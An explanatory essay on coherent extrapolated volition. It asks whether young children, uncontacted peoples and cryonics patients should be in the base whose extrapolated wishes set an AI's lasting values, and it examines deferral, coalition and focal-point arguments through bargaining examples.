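# Whether young children, uncontacted peoples and cryonics patients should count when a society's lasting values are set

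## The question and the proposal it comes from

A value-setting procedure fixes the aims that will shape the future for a long time. A constitutional convention is a mild example, since later generations can usually amend what it wrote. Philosophers worry more about stronger cases, above all the choice of goals for an AI system powerful enough to steer whatever comes after it. The best-known proposal for choosing those goals is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roughly, a superintelligent AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought longer.

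"People" here means everyone alive, including powerless people, who can neither express a preference in the procedure nor obstruct it. Yudkowsky names three such groups: very young children, uncontacted tribes, and cryonics patients, who are legally dead people whom cryonics organisations keep at low temperature in the hope of reviving them later. The question is whether their wishes should count when a society sets its lasting values and, if so, how anyone could find out what those wishes are.

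### Why membership matters more than in an election

Any collective decision needs a rule about whose views go into it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this rule "standing" and distinguishes it from measurement (how to find out what each member values) and aggregation (how to combine the answers). Designers have to settle all three at the start rather than leave them to the procedure, because it cannot run without them and the initial choices influence all later ones. Democracies face the same circularity when they decide who can vote on voting rights. Baum points out that women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

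That history also shows why an electorate that wrongly excludes people can be corrected. Elections are repeated, and between them the excluded can march, petition and embarrass those who can vote. A value-setting procedure may happen only once, with no later chance to include the people it left out.

Nobody knows how likely such permanence is. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century. Loosely, about a third of what is now undecided about how well the future goes would be settled by the end of the century. MacAskill thinks human extinction and AI takeover account for less than half of that reduction. The rest would come from things like lasting institutions and first claims on resources. For instance, if people divide up other star systems,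 owners might later trade them or give them away, but Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the final division would still closely follow the first. MacAskill says he has low confidence that events of this kind will happen, but the argument for taking membership seriously requires only a decent chance that they will.

A selfish person, group or nation could also get membership wrong on purpose, keeping others out to enlarge its own share of the future, as Bostrom (2014) warns in *Superintelligence*. Baum's later paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, adds that people can manipulate how values are measured and aggregated as well as standing, or who counts. Those who cannot complain would presumably be the easiest to exclude, so the fairness of the procedure matters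 a great deal. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, holds that because people disagree so deeply, the main task for theorists is to find fair processes for deciding which values to build into AI, rather than to find the one true moral theory.

### How CEV works

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred wanted box A only because he thought it held the diamond, and he will later wish he had asked for box B.

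Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A a *decision*, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along. Getting from the decision to the volition takes extrapolation, which means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, more reflection and better self-understanding. People do this for one another all the time. In a later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would ask for it if they knew what was in the refrigerator.

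A harder question is what Fred would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like. Fred is a hunter-gatherer from the "Islets of Langerhans" (jokingly named after clusters of cells in the pancreas), where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of teaching before he could answer. That teaching might produce any of several different Freds, each with a different answer, and the Fred of today might not recognise any of them. Still, some of his present wishes apply directly. He does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covers the solar system with paperclips.

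Yudkowsky's formula for CEV names several idealisations, or ways in which the extrapolated person differs from the actual one. The first is that we "knew more", as in the case of the diamond. The second is that we "thought faster", which also covers thinking better. For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought they would see a much simpler way and prefer it.

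The third condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were", is more demanding. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that the real cause is hatred and the explanation is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition, although Fred has decided on it.

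The fourth idealisation is that we "had grown up farther together". People form their views by arguing with others, imitating them and feeling ashamed in front of them, so the AI should not model what each person would become alone. Yudkowsky also hopes that some of these social forces make people nicer. Under a last clause, each person's own wishes govern the process, so the AI would check whether a person wants a given desire to count before counting it.

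The AI would work from knowledge of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain or perhaps only a rough model, so none of this requires him to say anything. This is why CEV could include powerless people such as infants, who cannot vote in an election but do have brains the AI could learn from.

Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he describes as ad hoc, for how badly extrapolation can go. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, or how much they could vary. Muddle is how much those wishes contradict one another, as when a man would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self, and how shaky the steps towards it were.

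The AI then has to combine billions of such results. It looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Where people would still disagree after their wishes were idealised, the AI should leave the question alone. On Arbital, Yudkowsky expects nearly everyone to agree on not being turned into paperclips but does not expect agreement on pizza toppings. If the results as a whole are too chaotic to interpret, the system should shut down safely rather than guess.

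Yudkowsky also wants "no" to be easier to reach than "yes". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

The exact rule for combining wishes can greatly change the outcome, including how much effect a very small group has. One candidate is Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain and can use their limited influence on what they care about most, which seems to favour minorities. Bargaining needs a fallback in case talks fail, and in the original version a lottery makes one random delegate dictator. The researcher Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in this fallback, and Yudkowsky explained it in a 2023 addition to the page. Suppose 1% of people sincerely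 want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so they would hand over the whole future to avoid it. Yudkowsky accepts this as sufficient reason to reject that fallback.

Two features of the design soften the worry about permanence. Yudkowsky presents CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first step for finding out what people want to replace it with. The answer might be a legislature, a different AI or nothing at all, and the first round could also admit new members to the next. In the same essay he has second thoughts about the weighting rules, because he fears that a duty to compromise would make the programmers' first draft too hard to replace. On Arbital he also advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, because it is too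 complicated to get right. He suggests that people could agree in advance to do it later, once a more limited system has got them past the immediate danger. Who is included in the first round still matters, because that round decides about the second.

### The extrapolation base and the people at its edge

The extrapolation base is the set of individuals whose wishes the AI extrapolates and combines. Yudkowsky's default is all humans now alive, with no extra weight for the programmers or the people who pay them.

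Bostrom lists cases that the word "everybody" leaves open. Some are at the margins of personhood, including embryos and foetuses, people who are brain-dead or in a permanent vegetative state, and people with severe dementia. Surgeons have sometimes cut the connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, and it is unclear whether each half should then get its own weight, and how large it should be. Bostrom also asks about people who have died, people not yet born, higher animals and other sentient creatures, digital minds and extraterrestrials.

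Bostrom mentions the option of starting with living adults and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to widen the base. He thinks the exact boundary may make little difference, since the marginal cases are few. That seems right for foetuses or patients in a vegetative state, but it is much less convincing for a base of adults only, because Baum puts about a quarter of the world's population under 15. Bostrom adds that people outside the base might still fare well if those inside care about them, but this is a separate and less secure way of counting.

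Yudkowsky defends the default on Arbital against wider bases, such as all mammals, all intelligent beings anywhere, or all the humans who have ever lived. His recurring reason is that animals, aliens and the dead are not here to protest or to withdraw their political support, whereas "the people who are still alive" includes everyone in the current political process. If most people's extrapolated wishes favour including the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964, the AI can add him afterwards.

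A reader may well object that a baby will not complain either. Yudkowsky himself asks why very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and retrievable cryonics patients "(if any)" should be included when none of them can vote for or against anything in their current state. He gives four short replies.

- CEV is largely an attempt "to not be a jerk", and disregarding what the living want because they have no power looks like worse behaviour than disregarding what the dead wanted.
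- These people will actually be present in the future that the procedure shapes.
- Their relatives might otherwise take offence.
- Including them keeps the boundary simple, so that it can serve as a focal point (also called a Schelling point), an option that parties settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

The replies cover all three groups together, though the groups are silent for quite different reasons.

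An infant wants milk, warmth and her mother, but has no settled wishes and no view on how the next thousand years should go. The difficulty in extrapolating her wishes is mostly what Yudkowsky calls "spread", since the adult she becomes depends on who raises her, in what language and with what beliefs. The problem may go deeper. Yudkowsky remarks that nothing in a six-month-old's mind aims at growing into an ordinary adult; that goal comes from her genes and parents. Extrapolating such a mind strictly on its own terms might produce a "super-infant", more capable but no closer to being grown up. This changes quickly with age, and a six-year-old has many wishes, some of them about other people.

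Members of uncontacted peoples are in nearly the opposite position. The adults have full adult wishes about their land, their children, their dead and very likely about strangers, but outsiders can't ask them about those wishes while respecting their isolation. Fred of the Islets is close to being one of them, and his case suggests where the difficulty lies. Their wishes may be perfectly definite, but they are far removed from a question about superintelligence, and an AI would have to work out their answer with very little evidence about them.

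Cryonics patients once had adult wishes and could state them. Some will have left letters, wills or friends who can report what they wanted, but the patients can't confirm any of it or change their minds. Their place in the default base is the least certain of the three groups because it depends on whether they are "retrievable". If future medicine can revive them, they resemble patients in a long coma, and Yudkowsky counts them among the living. If it can't, they are dead, and the default excludes the dead. The law already treats them as dead, though nobody can yet show whether that is correct.

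## Having a say and being cared about by those who have one

Almost everyone would agree that a four-year-old's welfare should count when a society sets its lasting values, but it could count in different ways. Suppose a family with a four-year-old, Ana, is deciding whether to move abroad. Her parents could try to work out what she would want if she understood the choice, and give that the same weight as their own wishes. In a value-setting procedure, this is direct inclusion, where a person's own extrapolated wishes are an input. Or the parents could consider only their own wishes, which include Ana's happiness because they love her. This is indirect inclusion, where a person counts only as far as those directly included care about her. The law also forbids the parents to move away and leave Ana behind, and a right of that kind holds whatever the people deciding want.

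Ana's welfare counts in all of these cases, so telling a designer that "their welfare should count" doesn't specify what to build. With indirect inclusion, the AI acts on what other people want for Ana, which may not be what she would want, and how much weight she gets depends on how much they care about her. A fixed right doesn't depend on anyone caring about her, but somebody has to write it correctly in advance.

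Having a vote doesn't give a person much protection either. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in the lottery fallback, concludes from it that any AI that does what a group wants will let the group outweigh a person on questions about that person, however one defines the group. If Steve is one man in a base of billions, his extrapolated wishes are an input, but so are everyone else's wishes about him. When the AI decides which of those to adopt, the billions outweigh him, as they do on every other question. The proposed remedy is a kind of personal veto. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it amounts to concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else in the base.

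In principle, a veto like this could also protect people outside the base. It would stop anyone who wants to hurt Ana, but it would protect her much less from people who misjudge what is good for her. Parents who keep her ignorant of other religions to save her soul, for example, believe they are acting for her well-being.

Yudkowsky refuses to write any rights into CEV itself. When a questioner in his 2004 essay worries that a majority could coerce a minority, he answers that an AI can learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in it. A programmer who writes in a bill of rights is therefore imposing his own beliefs on everyone else, which Yudkowsky counts as taking over the world. He also expects that if he wrote down ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes will put a bill of rights into whatever replaces CEV, perhaps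 one that nobody can ever repeal.

But programmers can't be so modest about the extrapolation base, because they have to choose it themselves. Brian Tomasik points out in *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, that any choice of whom to include already puts the programmers' own values into the process.

### The argument from deferral

Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that the base can stay narrow because indirect inclusion is enough, using mammals as an example. If we ought to care about mammals for their own sake, and even let their extrapolated wishes help decide the Earth's future, he expects that nearly all of us would come to think so after enough thought. Our extrapolated wishes would then include mammals without any help from the programmers. If we wouldn't come to think so, he concludes that it wasn't right to include them. Writing mammals in beforehand gains nothing in the first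 case, and in the second it may make permanent a mistake that we would have noticed later.

He also worries that mammals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. Extrapolated animals could outvote the humans and choose a world where they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. One can care about an animal's welfare without wanting its extrapolated self to vote.

The argument from deferral looks as good for children, uncontacted peoples and cryonics patients as it does for mammals. If any of these groups should have a say, the extrapolated adults will give them one.

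Yudkowsky admits that the reasoning for excluding mammals would equally let the AI's builders include only themselves. Including the rest of humanity could be a mistake by the builders' own standards, and if it is right, their extrapolated wishes will bring it about. Other people's extrapolated wishes might also contain some horror, and the builders can care about other people without giving them a vote. To avoid this conclusion, Yudkowsky needs his political reason for excluding mammals, which is that they aren't here to protest, and that reason seems to exclude babies too.

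An argument that would justify a base of a dozen programmers is probably flawed. The weak step seems to be the claim that it isn't right to include someone unless the extrapolated wishes of the people already included favour it. This makes one group's considered verdict the standard of what is right, but the dispute is about which group to consult, and another group might well reach a different verdict.

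The worry about fixing a mistake also applies both to including children and to excluding them. CEV's first round chooses its own replacement, so in principle a later round could remove children from the base as easily as add them. If the chance of later correction makes it tolerable to exclude children wrongly, the same is true of including them wrongly. The remaining questions would be which mistake does more harm while it lasts and which is harder to undo.

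Yudkowsky's warning that we could be wrong to think mammals matter morally doesn't apply to children. Nobody seriously doubts that a four-year-old matters, so the only open question is whether she should have a say.

None of this shows that the adults would neglect her. How well they would look after her depends partly on the rule for combining people's wishes. Yudkowsky is optimistic about animals because few people would gain much by hurting them in a world with superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. Bostrom is more worried because he thinks that if the AI acts only where people broadly agree, an ungenerous group inside the base could block protection for those outside it.

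Both could be right, given that Yudkowsky wants "no" to be easier to reach than "yes". A ban on cruelty to children only rules things out, so it should pass easily. But if children need adults to set aside resources for them until they grow up, that specific positive act requires much wider agreement, and a stingy minority might be able to block it. People who depend on indirect inclusion would then be fairly safe from attack but much less sure of getting anything.

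The argument also assumes that people who think longer will care more about outsiders. Tomasik doubts that reflection will change people that much. People have thought hard about abortion and still disagree, and some human wishes are appalling, such as the wish that sinful children should burn forever. Someone who replied to Tomasik expected that wish to disappear with slightly more intelligence and wisdom, or else to be outweighed by the children's own desire not to be tortured. The reply is reasonable, but the children's desire can outweigh that wish only if the children are in the base. If they aren't, they depend on other adults to object on their behalf.

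### A CEV of one chief executive

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret tests indirect inclusion by applying it to people who would obviously object. In a hypothetical "CEO-CEV", the AI extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that first builds it. In a "men-CEV", it extrapolates only men. Everyone else's interests would count only as much as the chief executive, or men, cared about them after thinking under ideal conditions.

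Moret grants that the people included might turn out to care about everyone equally. We would still reject both schemes if ordinary CEV were available, because there is a real chance that they wouldn't, and the people left out would then suffer. The argument from deferral implies that men-CEV is acceptable, since men's extrapolated wishes will give women a say if women should have one. Hardly anyone would be satisfied with that. An electorate of men did give American women the vote, but this is no reason to think the electorate should have been all male to begin with.

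Moret uses the analogy to argue for a much wider base that covers every sentient being, including animals and any future digital minds that can suffer. The analogy fits powerless humans more closely, since it is already about humans, but several of the considerations that come with it apply differently to them.

One factor is how much the people inside the base care about those outside it. Moret thinks that almost any group of humans would, on reflection, care much more about other humans than humanity would care about animals, because people care most about those who are close and similar to them. Factory farming is part of the evidence for this. If men had treated everyone else the way people treat farmed animals, we would expect far worse from men-CEV than we do.

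Among those outside the base, children have about the best chance of being cared about by people in it. Most adults know some children and love a few, and all adults were once children. An uncontacted people is far from nearly everyone in the base, both geographically and in language and custom. A cryonics patient may have nobody left alive who knew him. Indirect inclusion therefore looks most dependable for infants, whose own wishes are the hardest to extrapolate, and least dependable for adults who have, or once had, definite wishes.

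The possible harm also differs in scale. Moret's most urgent argument is about astronomical suffering. Digital minds would be easy to copy, wild animals can suffer for generations without anyone sustaining the process, and it can be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar kind of mind is suffering at all. Biological humans, as Moret says, don't share these features, so leaving some of them out is much less likely to cause a catastrophe of that size.

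Powerless humans have less at stake than animals do, but the drawbacks and risks of including them are also much smaller. Yudkowsky fears that some non-human minds would have extrapolated wishes as alien as those of a parasitic wasp. Human children are unlikely to, with the possible exception of very young infants whom the AI extrapolates strictly on their own terms. Moret also admits that trying to include all sentient beings could backfire. Opponents might fight the attempt and leave animals worse off, or the AI might learn to value digital minds, create a great many of them, and fail to notice that they were suffering. Adding the world's children to the base seems unlikely to cause either outcome.

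### What a say adds

Suppose a society has 100 people, 30 of them children, and everyone in the base has equal influence. Suppose also that adults spend 20% of their influence on children's concerns. If the base contains only the 70 adults, children's concerns get 20% of the total influence. If it contains everyone, they get 44%, with 30% coming from the children and 14% from the adults (a fifth of their 70%).

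The 20% is made up, and a different figure changes the comparison. If adults used none of their influence for children, the totals would be 0% for a base of adults and 30% for a base of everyone. If they used half, the totals would be 50% and 65%. A say of their own therefore makes the most difference to children when adults care about them least.

The 44% includes both children's own wishes and adults' wishes for them, so a sceptic could object that it counts children, who are only 30% of the population, twice. In one sense it doesn't, because each person has one share of influence and adults may use theirs however they like. Nobody suggests taking away a popular teacher's vote because a hundred friends want her to do well. The alternative would be to disregard adults' wishes about children, which would mean telling parents that what they care about most doesn't count.

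Still, the objection has some merit, because 44% is probably too high. Extrapolated adults would know how the procedure works and who else is in it. Those who only want children to get a fair share would see that children already have 30% and would use their own influence elsewhere. If every adult reasoned like this, the total would fall to 30%. But a father who wants particular things for his own daughter would probably still use his influence for her, so the true figure should be between 30% and 44%.

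The example also assumes that children use all their influence for themselves. If they used 20% of it for adults' concerns, as the adults do for theirs, they would keep 24%, and the adults' 14% would bring the total to 38%. They would probably use some of it for others, since even six-year-olds have wishes about other people.

A bigger problem with adding the two numbers is that the 14% goes to what adults want for children and the 30% goes to what the children themselves would want, and these can conflict. Suppose Ana's parents want her to keep their religion all her life, but an older and better-informed Ana would leave it. A base of adults includes her parents' side of this disagreement but not hers. Even if the adults devoted 44% of their influence to children, matching the wider base's total, Ana's side would still be missing unless some other adult happened to take it.

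Indirect inclusion also uses up some of the influence of the people who care about those left out. Arbital gives Yudkowsky's view that if you care about animals and the majority doesn't, it is reasonable for you to use some of your own influence to protect them. Otherwise the programmers would be favouring your wishes over your neighbour's. For children, this burden falls mainly on parents. If the base includes only adults, a single mother of five has one share to use for six people, while a neighbour without children has one share for himself. The children didn't choose to depend on a sixth of a share each, even if their mother chose to have them.

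### Starting small and widening later

Perhaps nobody has to settle at the outset who will ultimately have a say. Bostrom's option starts with living adults and lets them decide whether to include others. In Yudkowsky's version, the majority's extrapolated wishes could determine whether citizenship is extended to chimpanzees in the next round.

Starting with adults has some practical appeal because it postpones extrapolating infants until the system is better at extrapolation, and it takes the decision about them away from the programmers. However, similar reasoning can justify starting with far fewer people. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* argues for a small, chosen group. The first round only has to find a better successor, and Yudkowsky has suggested a "Last Judge" as a safeguard in case it goes wrong. This trusted person would look at the result and could approve or stop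 it, but couldn't change it.

A small group needn't consist only of adults, though. If about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about 250 children. If the aim is to make the first round more manageable, a lottery would do that without excluding children in advance.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed deciding who counts separately from deciding which values to pursue. The AI would first run CEV on whatever people are available, solely to determine what should count as a human. It would then run CEV again on everything in that class to determine which values to pursue. Hubinger mainly objects that using everyone now alive depends too much on chance and invites manipulation, but the proposal also matters for powerless people, because the first group would decide only who counts and then have no more influence than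 anyone else.

The question the group has to answer may also matter. Adults have some reason to exclude others when asked who should share power with them, but it would be very odd for them to leave out babies when asked who is human. The advantage of asking the second question may be limited, though, because extrapolated adults are well informed and would know that their definition also determined who shared power.

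Most people who replied to Hubinger thought the extra step unnecessary. One preferred to start with roughly all living humans above some threshold of development, then let their extrapolated wishes expand or shrink the group. That respondent argued that fixing a special procedure in advance gives any powerful faction that dislikes it one more motive to seize power and change it. Even if that is right, a developmental threshold would exclude infants from the start, and a group that can shrink could exclude other people later.

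Another, more sceptical reply was that fixing the step in advance helps only if the people in charge wouldn't otherwise take it, and that people that selfish or thoughtless would get hundreds of other choices wrong too. This is a good reason not to expect too much from any single safeguard. It seems weaker as an argument about membership, because including more people changes who makes those other choices. Adults who are fair to one another might also be less fair to people who aren't there.

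Another reply, again based on deferral, is that the people in the base already have wishes about past and future people, which should be enough to prevent radical injustice even if the result isn't perfectly fair. How reassuring this is depends on whether they would act on those wishes when it meant giving up some of their own influence.

### If the first group says no

Yudkowsky thinks a group could refuse to share even if the base included everyone at the start. He imagines that only 20% of humanity turn out to be nice once the AI has extrapolated them. The other 80% wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, but they might rewrite the procedure to include only themselves, or make sure that the 20% also grew up selfish. He calls this "a real possibility" under his design but declines to add a rule against it, because every patch adds complexity and could block something that made more sense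 than the programmers realised.

Being in the first round therefore doesn't guarantee a person a place in the second, but it does make them harder to remove. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 people, any change to the base needs two-thirds of the votes. (CEV doesn't simply count votes, but they make the example easier to follow.) If the base starts with the 70 adults, it takes 47 votes to let the children in, so 24 adults can keep them out indefinitely. If the base starts with everyone, it takes 67 votes to remove the children, so if all 30 children are against it, 67 of the 70 adults would have to agree.

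With a simple majority, it would take 35 adults to keep the children out and 51 to remove them, a smaller but still considerable difference. The children's opposition might also count for less than it does in these figures, since CEV gives less weight to wishes that are hard to predict. Even so, wrongly leaving children out looks harder to correct than wrongly including them.

In the later account on Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a check that might deal with a selfish majority. His example is a world in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, want it to be legal to own artificial people as slaves. The AI would first extrapolate everyone. It would then extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and they would vote yes or no on the result without being able to amend it. The AI would also remove any thought of rejecting the result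 in the hope of a better one, so that the contributors judged only whether it was too horrible to allow.

If they said no, the AI would extrapolate all living humans again, but discard the parts of people that would ignore what others want or not care about their welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and if they still said no, the AI would shut down safely. Yudkowsky likes the poetic justice of this, because someone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others has no good complaint when others remove that part of them without asking.

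A check like this weakens the case for starting with a narrow base. If the builders fear that including extrapolated children, or anyone else, would lead to something horrible, they can include them anyway and reject the result if it is bad. Yudkowsky notes that one could also try a base that includes animals before falling back on humans, but he again answers that animals play no part in the politics of the project.

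The check is fairly weak protection for powerless people. It applies only if the contributors find the result horrible, and they might not feel that way about a future that mildly neglects children or gives uncontacted peoples a little less than everyone else. The contributors are researchers, funders and others with some power over the project, so children would be relying on a second group of adults to care about them after the first had failed to.

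The fallback could even work against the youngest, because it removes the parts of an extrapolated person that would ignore others if unrestrained. If a six-month-old, extrapolated strictly on her own terms, would become a "super-infant" who never learned to care about anyone else, the AI might discard most or all of her contribution. She would again depend on the remaining adults, though the AI would have removed their most selfish parts.

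## Whether only people with power need to be included

The contributors in Yudkowsky's check get an extra vote because they built the AI, paid for it or otherwise helped the project. Some people think this kind of power is also the main reason to include everyone else. On this view, the builders of a superintelligent AI would take other people's wishes into account because they need those people to help, or at least not to interfere.

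### The coalition argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, gave a blunt version of this argument in the forum's comments on Gordon Seidoh Worley's post *Moral Alignment*. Worley had argued, following an idea of Ronen Bar's, that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings, not only humans. Another user, Julian Bradshaw, agreed that it seemed unjust for CEV to treat only humans as a source of values. Bradshaw imagined a society in which only a quarter of the thinking, feeling beings are human, and thought it would clearly be wrong for the AI in charge not to give the rest primary consideration.

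Habryka replied that people who say this seem to confuse morality with game theory. Everyone would ideally like the AI to follow their own values and nobody else's. This needn't be selfish, because those values may include a lot of concern for other people and for animals. But sharing influence with someone makes the AI follow your own values less, and the reason to accept that is that you need their cooperation. You need it only from those who can help or obstruct the project, so you need to include only them.

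Habryka calls inclusion in the base "a question of power, and associated need to coordinate, not caring". On this view, humans belong in the base because they are a natural coalition that ultimately controls what future AI systems will care about. Habryka adds that powerful AI systems might belong too, if people end up cooperating with them. Animals are left out because nobody has to coordinate with them, but they will get a share of the future if the people in control want them to have one.

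Habryka was talking about animals, but the argument applies equally to powerless humans. A six-month-old can't write code, invest money, go on strike or sabotage a data centre. Members of an uncontacted people can drive away a stranger who comes too close, but they can't affect a project they have never heard of. A cryonics patient can't do anything. Anyone who accepts only the coalition argument should leave out all three groups and rely on indirect inclusion to protect them.

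If only people with power had to be included, young children, uncontacted peoples and cryonics patients would not be the only ones left out. A subsistence farmer in Malawi can vote and protest, but that seems unlikely to slow down an AI company in California. Workers and soldiers have some power today because the powerful need them, and they would lose much of it if machines could do their jobs. By the time a society set its lasting values, an argument that excludes babies because they lack power might exclude most adults as well.

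The argument also shows less about powerful people than it seems to, because the builders could get their cooperation in other ways. An investor might be content with money, and a government with a promise that the AI will leave its territory alone. The builders need to satisfy these people, but they may not need to extrapolate their wishes to do so.

Participants in the thread disagreed about whether Yudkowsky reasons like this. One thought he refers to humanity simply because humanity's values are the ones he cares about, while Habryka pointed to the political reason Yudkowsky gives on Arbital for leaving animals out. Both readings have some support. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred funds the AI, Grace works on it and Evelyn decides not to oppose it, and he considers why these three should share control with everyone else. Keeping other people's support is one reason, but he also mentions fairness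 and deferring to a wiser process. He adds that nobody can worry about losing the support of a selfish majority that never supported or even permitted the project, though the point applies equally to babies.

The participant who questioned Habryka's reading had a more serious objection, which was that if bargaining settles who counts, heads of state and the employees of AI companies will probably get far more than an equal share. Habryka agreed that the bargaining problem is hard but thought "all of humanity equally" was the most natural point for people to settle on. The critic knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by weighing everyone in the world equally, and thought it much more likely that a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, would agree on an ad hoc split.

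Habryka found that implausible too, because people will want to check the AI's instructions, which favours simple principles, and a very unequal deal would alarm those who did badly from it. They might then race to build their own AI first, and that race could lose everyone the future.

Habryka may be right about the danger of a race, but the critic seems right about what the coalition argument implies. If people get a share of influence in exchange for their cooperation, those whose cooperation is more valuable can demand a larger share. Habryka argues for equal shares by adding a claim about focal points. Without that claim, the argument provides no reason to include powerless people either.

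### What C has to offer

Suppose three people, A, B and C, are dividing one unit of influence over the future. If they can't agree, A and B each get 0.3 and C gets nothing. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two bargainers that extends easily to three. Under it, A, B and C should choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. A person's gain is what they get beyond what they could secure alone.

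Here the product is (a − 0.3) × (b − 0.3) × c. A and B can each secure 0.3 alone, which leaves 0.4 to share. The product is largest when the three gains are equal, at 0.133 each, so A and B end up with 0.433 each and C with 0.133.

If A and B bargain without C, they split the same 0.4 two ways and end up with 0.5 each. Including C therefore leaves each of them with 0.067 less, and they get nothing in return.

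C does so well in the three-way bargain because the calculation assumes that nobody can have any of the remaining 0.4 until all three agree, which in effect gives C a veto. But A and B can divide the whole unit without C's consent. The Shapley value, another standard tool, gives each person a share based on how much they add, on average, to the groups they might join. C adds nothing to any group, so C's Shapley value is zero.

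C would do better if C could cause damage. Suppose C, if left out, could destroy part of the unit. A and B would each bear half of the loss, so they would rather let C in once C could destroy more than 0.133 of the unit. Powerless people can't destroy any of it.

Including C in the bargain still wouldn't make C an equal. Suppose A is a head of state who could secure 0.6 alone, B is an ordinary citizen who could secure 0.1, and C could secure nothing. If the three split the remaining 0.3 equally, A gets 0.7, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.1, which illustrates the critic's worry. Powerless people need somebody to let them into the bargain, and they also need a rule that ignores how little they could secure alone.

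### Offended relatives

One reason Yudkowsky gives for including powerless people is that their relatives might take offence if they were left out. This fits the coalition argument quite well, since a baby's parents can make trouble for the project even though she can't.

Suppose A is C's mother and values influence for C at some fraction of the same amount for herself. Including C reduces her influence by 0.067 and gives C 0.133, so she will favour it if that fraction is more than a half. She doesn't have to care about C as much as about herself, because half of C's share comes from B. I leave out here that her affection might also change how she bargains.

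B would still rather keep C out. A could threaten to walk away, but then she would drop from 0.5 to 0.3 and C would still get nothing. The threat is believable only if she minds the insult to her child more than losing 0.2. One mother might well back down, but there are billions of parents, and telling them that their children's wishes didn't count could cause a great deal of trouble for the project.

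This reply doesn't help a newborn orphan with no living relatives, who has no family to offend. Strangers might object out of kindness, but the orphan would then depend on how much they care. The reply also protects other children unequally, because the builders have more to fear from offending a parent who is a senator than one who is a refugee.

The argument can be repaired fairly well in the case of orphans. Parents know they could die before the procedure takes place, so a mother bargaining for her daughter has reason to insist on a rule that would still cover the girl as an orphan. A rule that covered future orphans but left out existing ones would be strange and complicated. Parents' self-interested caution, or at least their caution on behalf of their own children, could then protect children who have no one to bargain for them.

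The same repair doesn't work for an uncontacted people. If its members have no kin outside the group, all their relatives are in the same position and know nothing about the project. No outsider has to worry that a niece or grandson will become uncontacted. Activists might protest on the group's behalf, but this is again concern from strangers. Cryonics patients are in between, since some have living families and others have no one left who would take offence.

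Even relatives who object may not want direct inclusion. Ana's parents might rather have extra votes for themselves than a procedure that could favour her wishes over their religion, and they might even be offended by her inclusion. The builders could placate such parents without giving Ana any say.

### Everyone alive as a simple boundary

Yudkowsky also replies that including powerless people keeps the boundary simple. A simple boundary may serve as a focal point, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. It was a better place to meet only because each person expected the other to think of it. In the same way, people might settle on "everyone alive" as the base because any other choice would start an argument about who else to leave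 out.

A commenter on Arbital doubts that there is any such point, and imagines five people who each want a different rule:

- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature that the AI can plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow people's current influence in the world.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for all humans who have ever lived.
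- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

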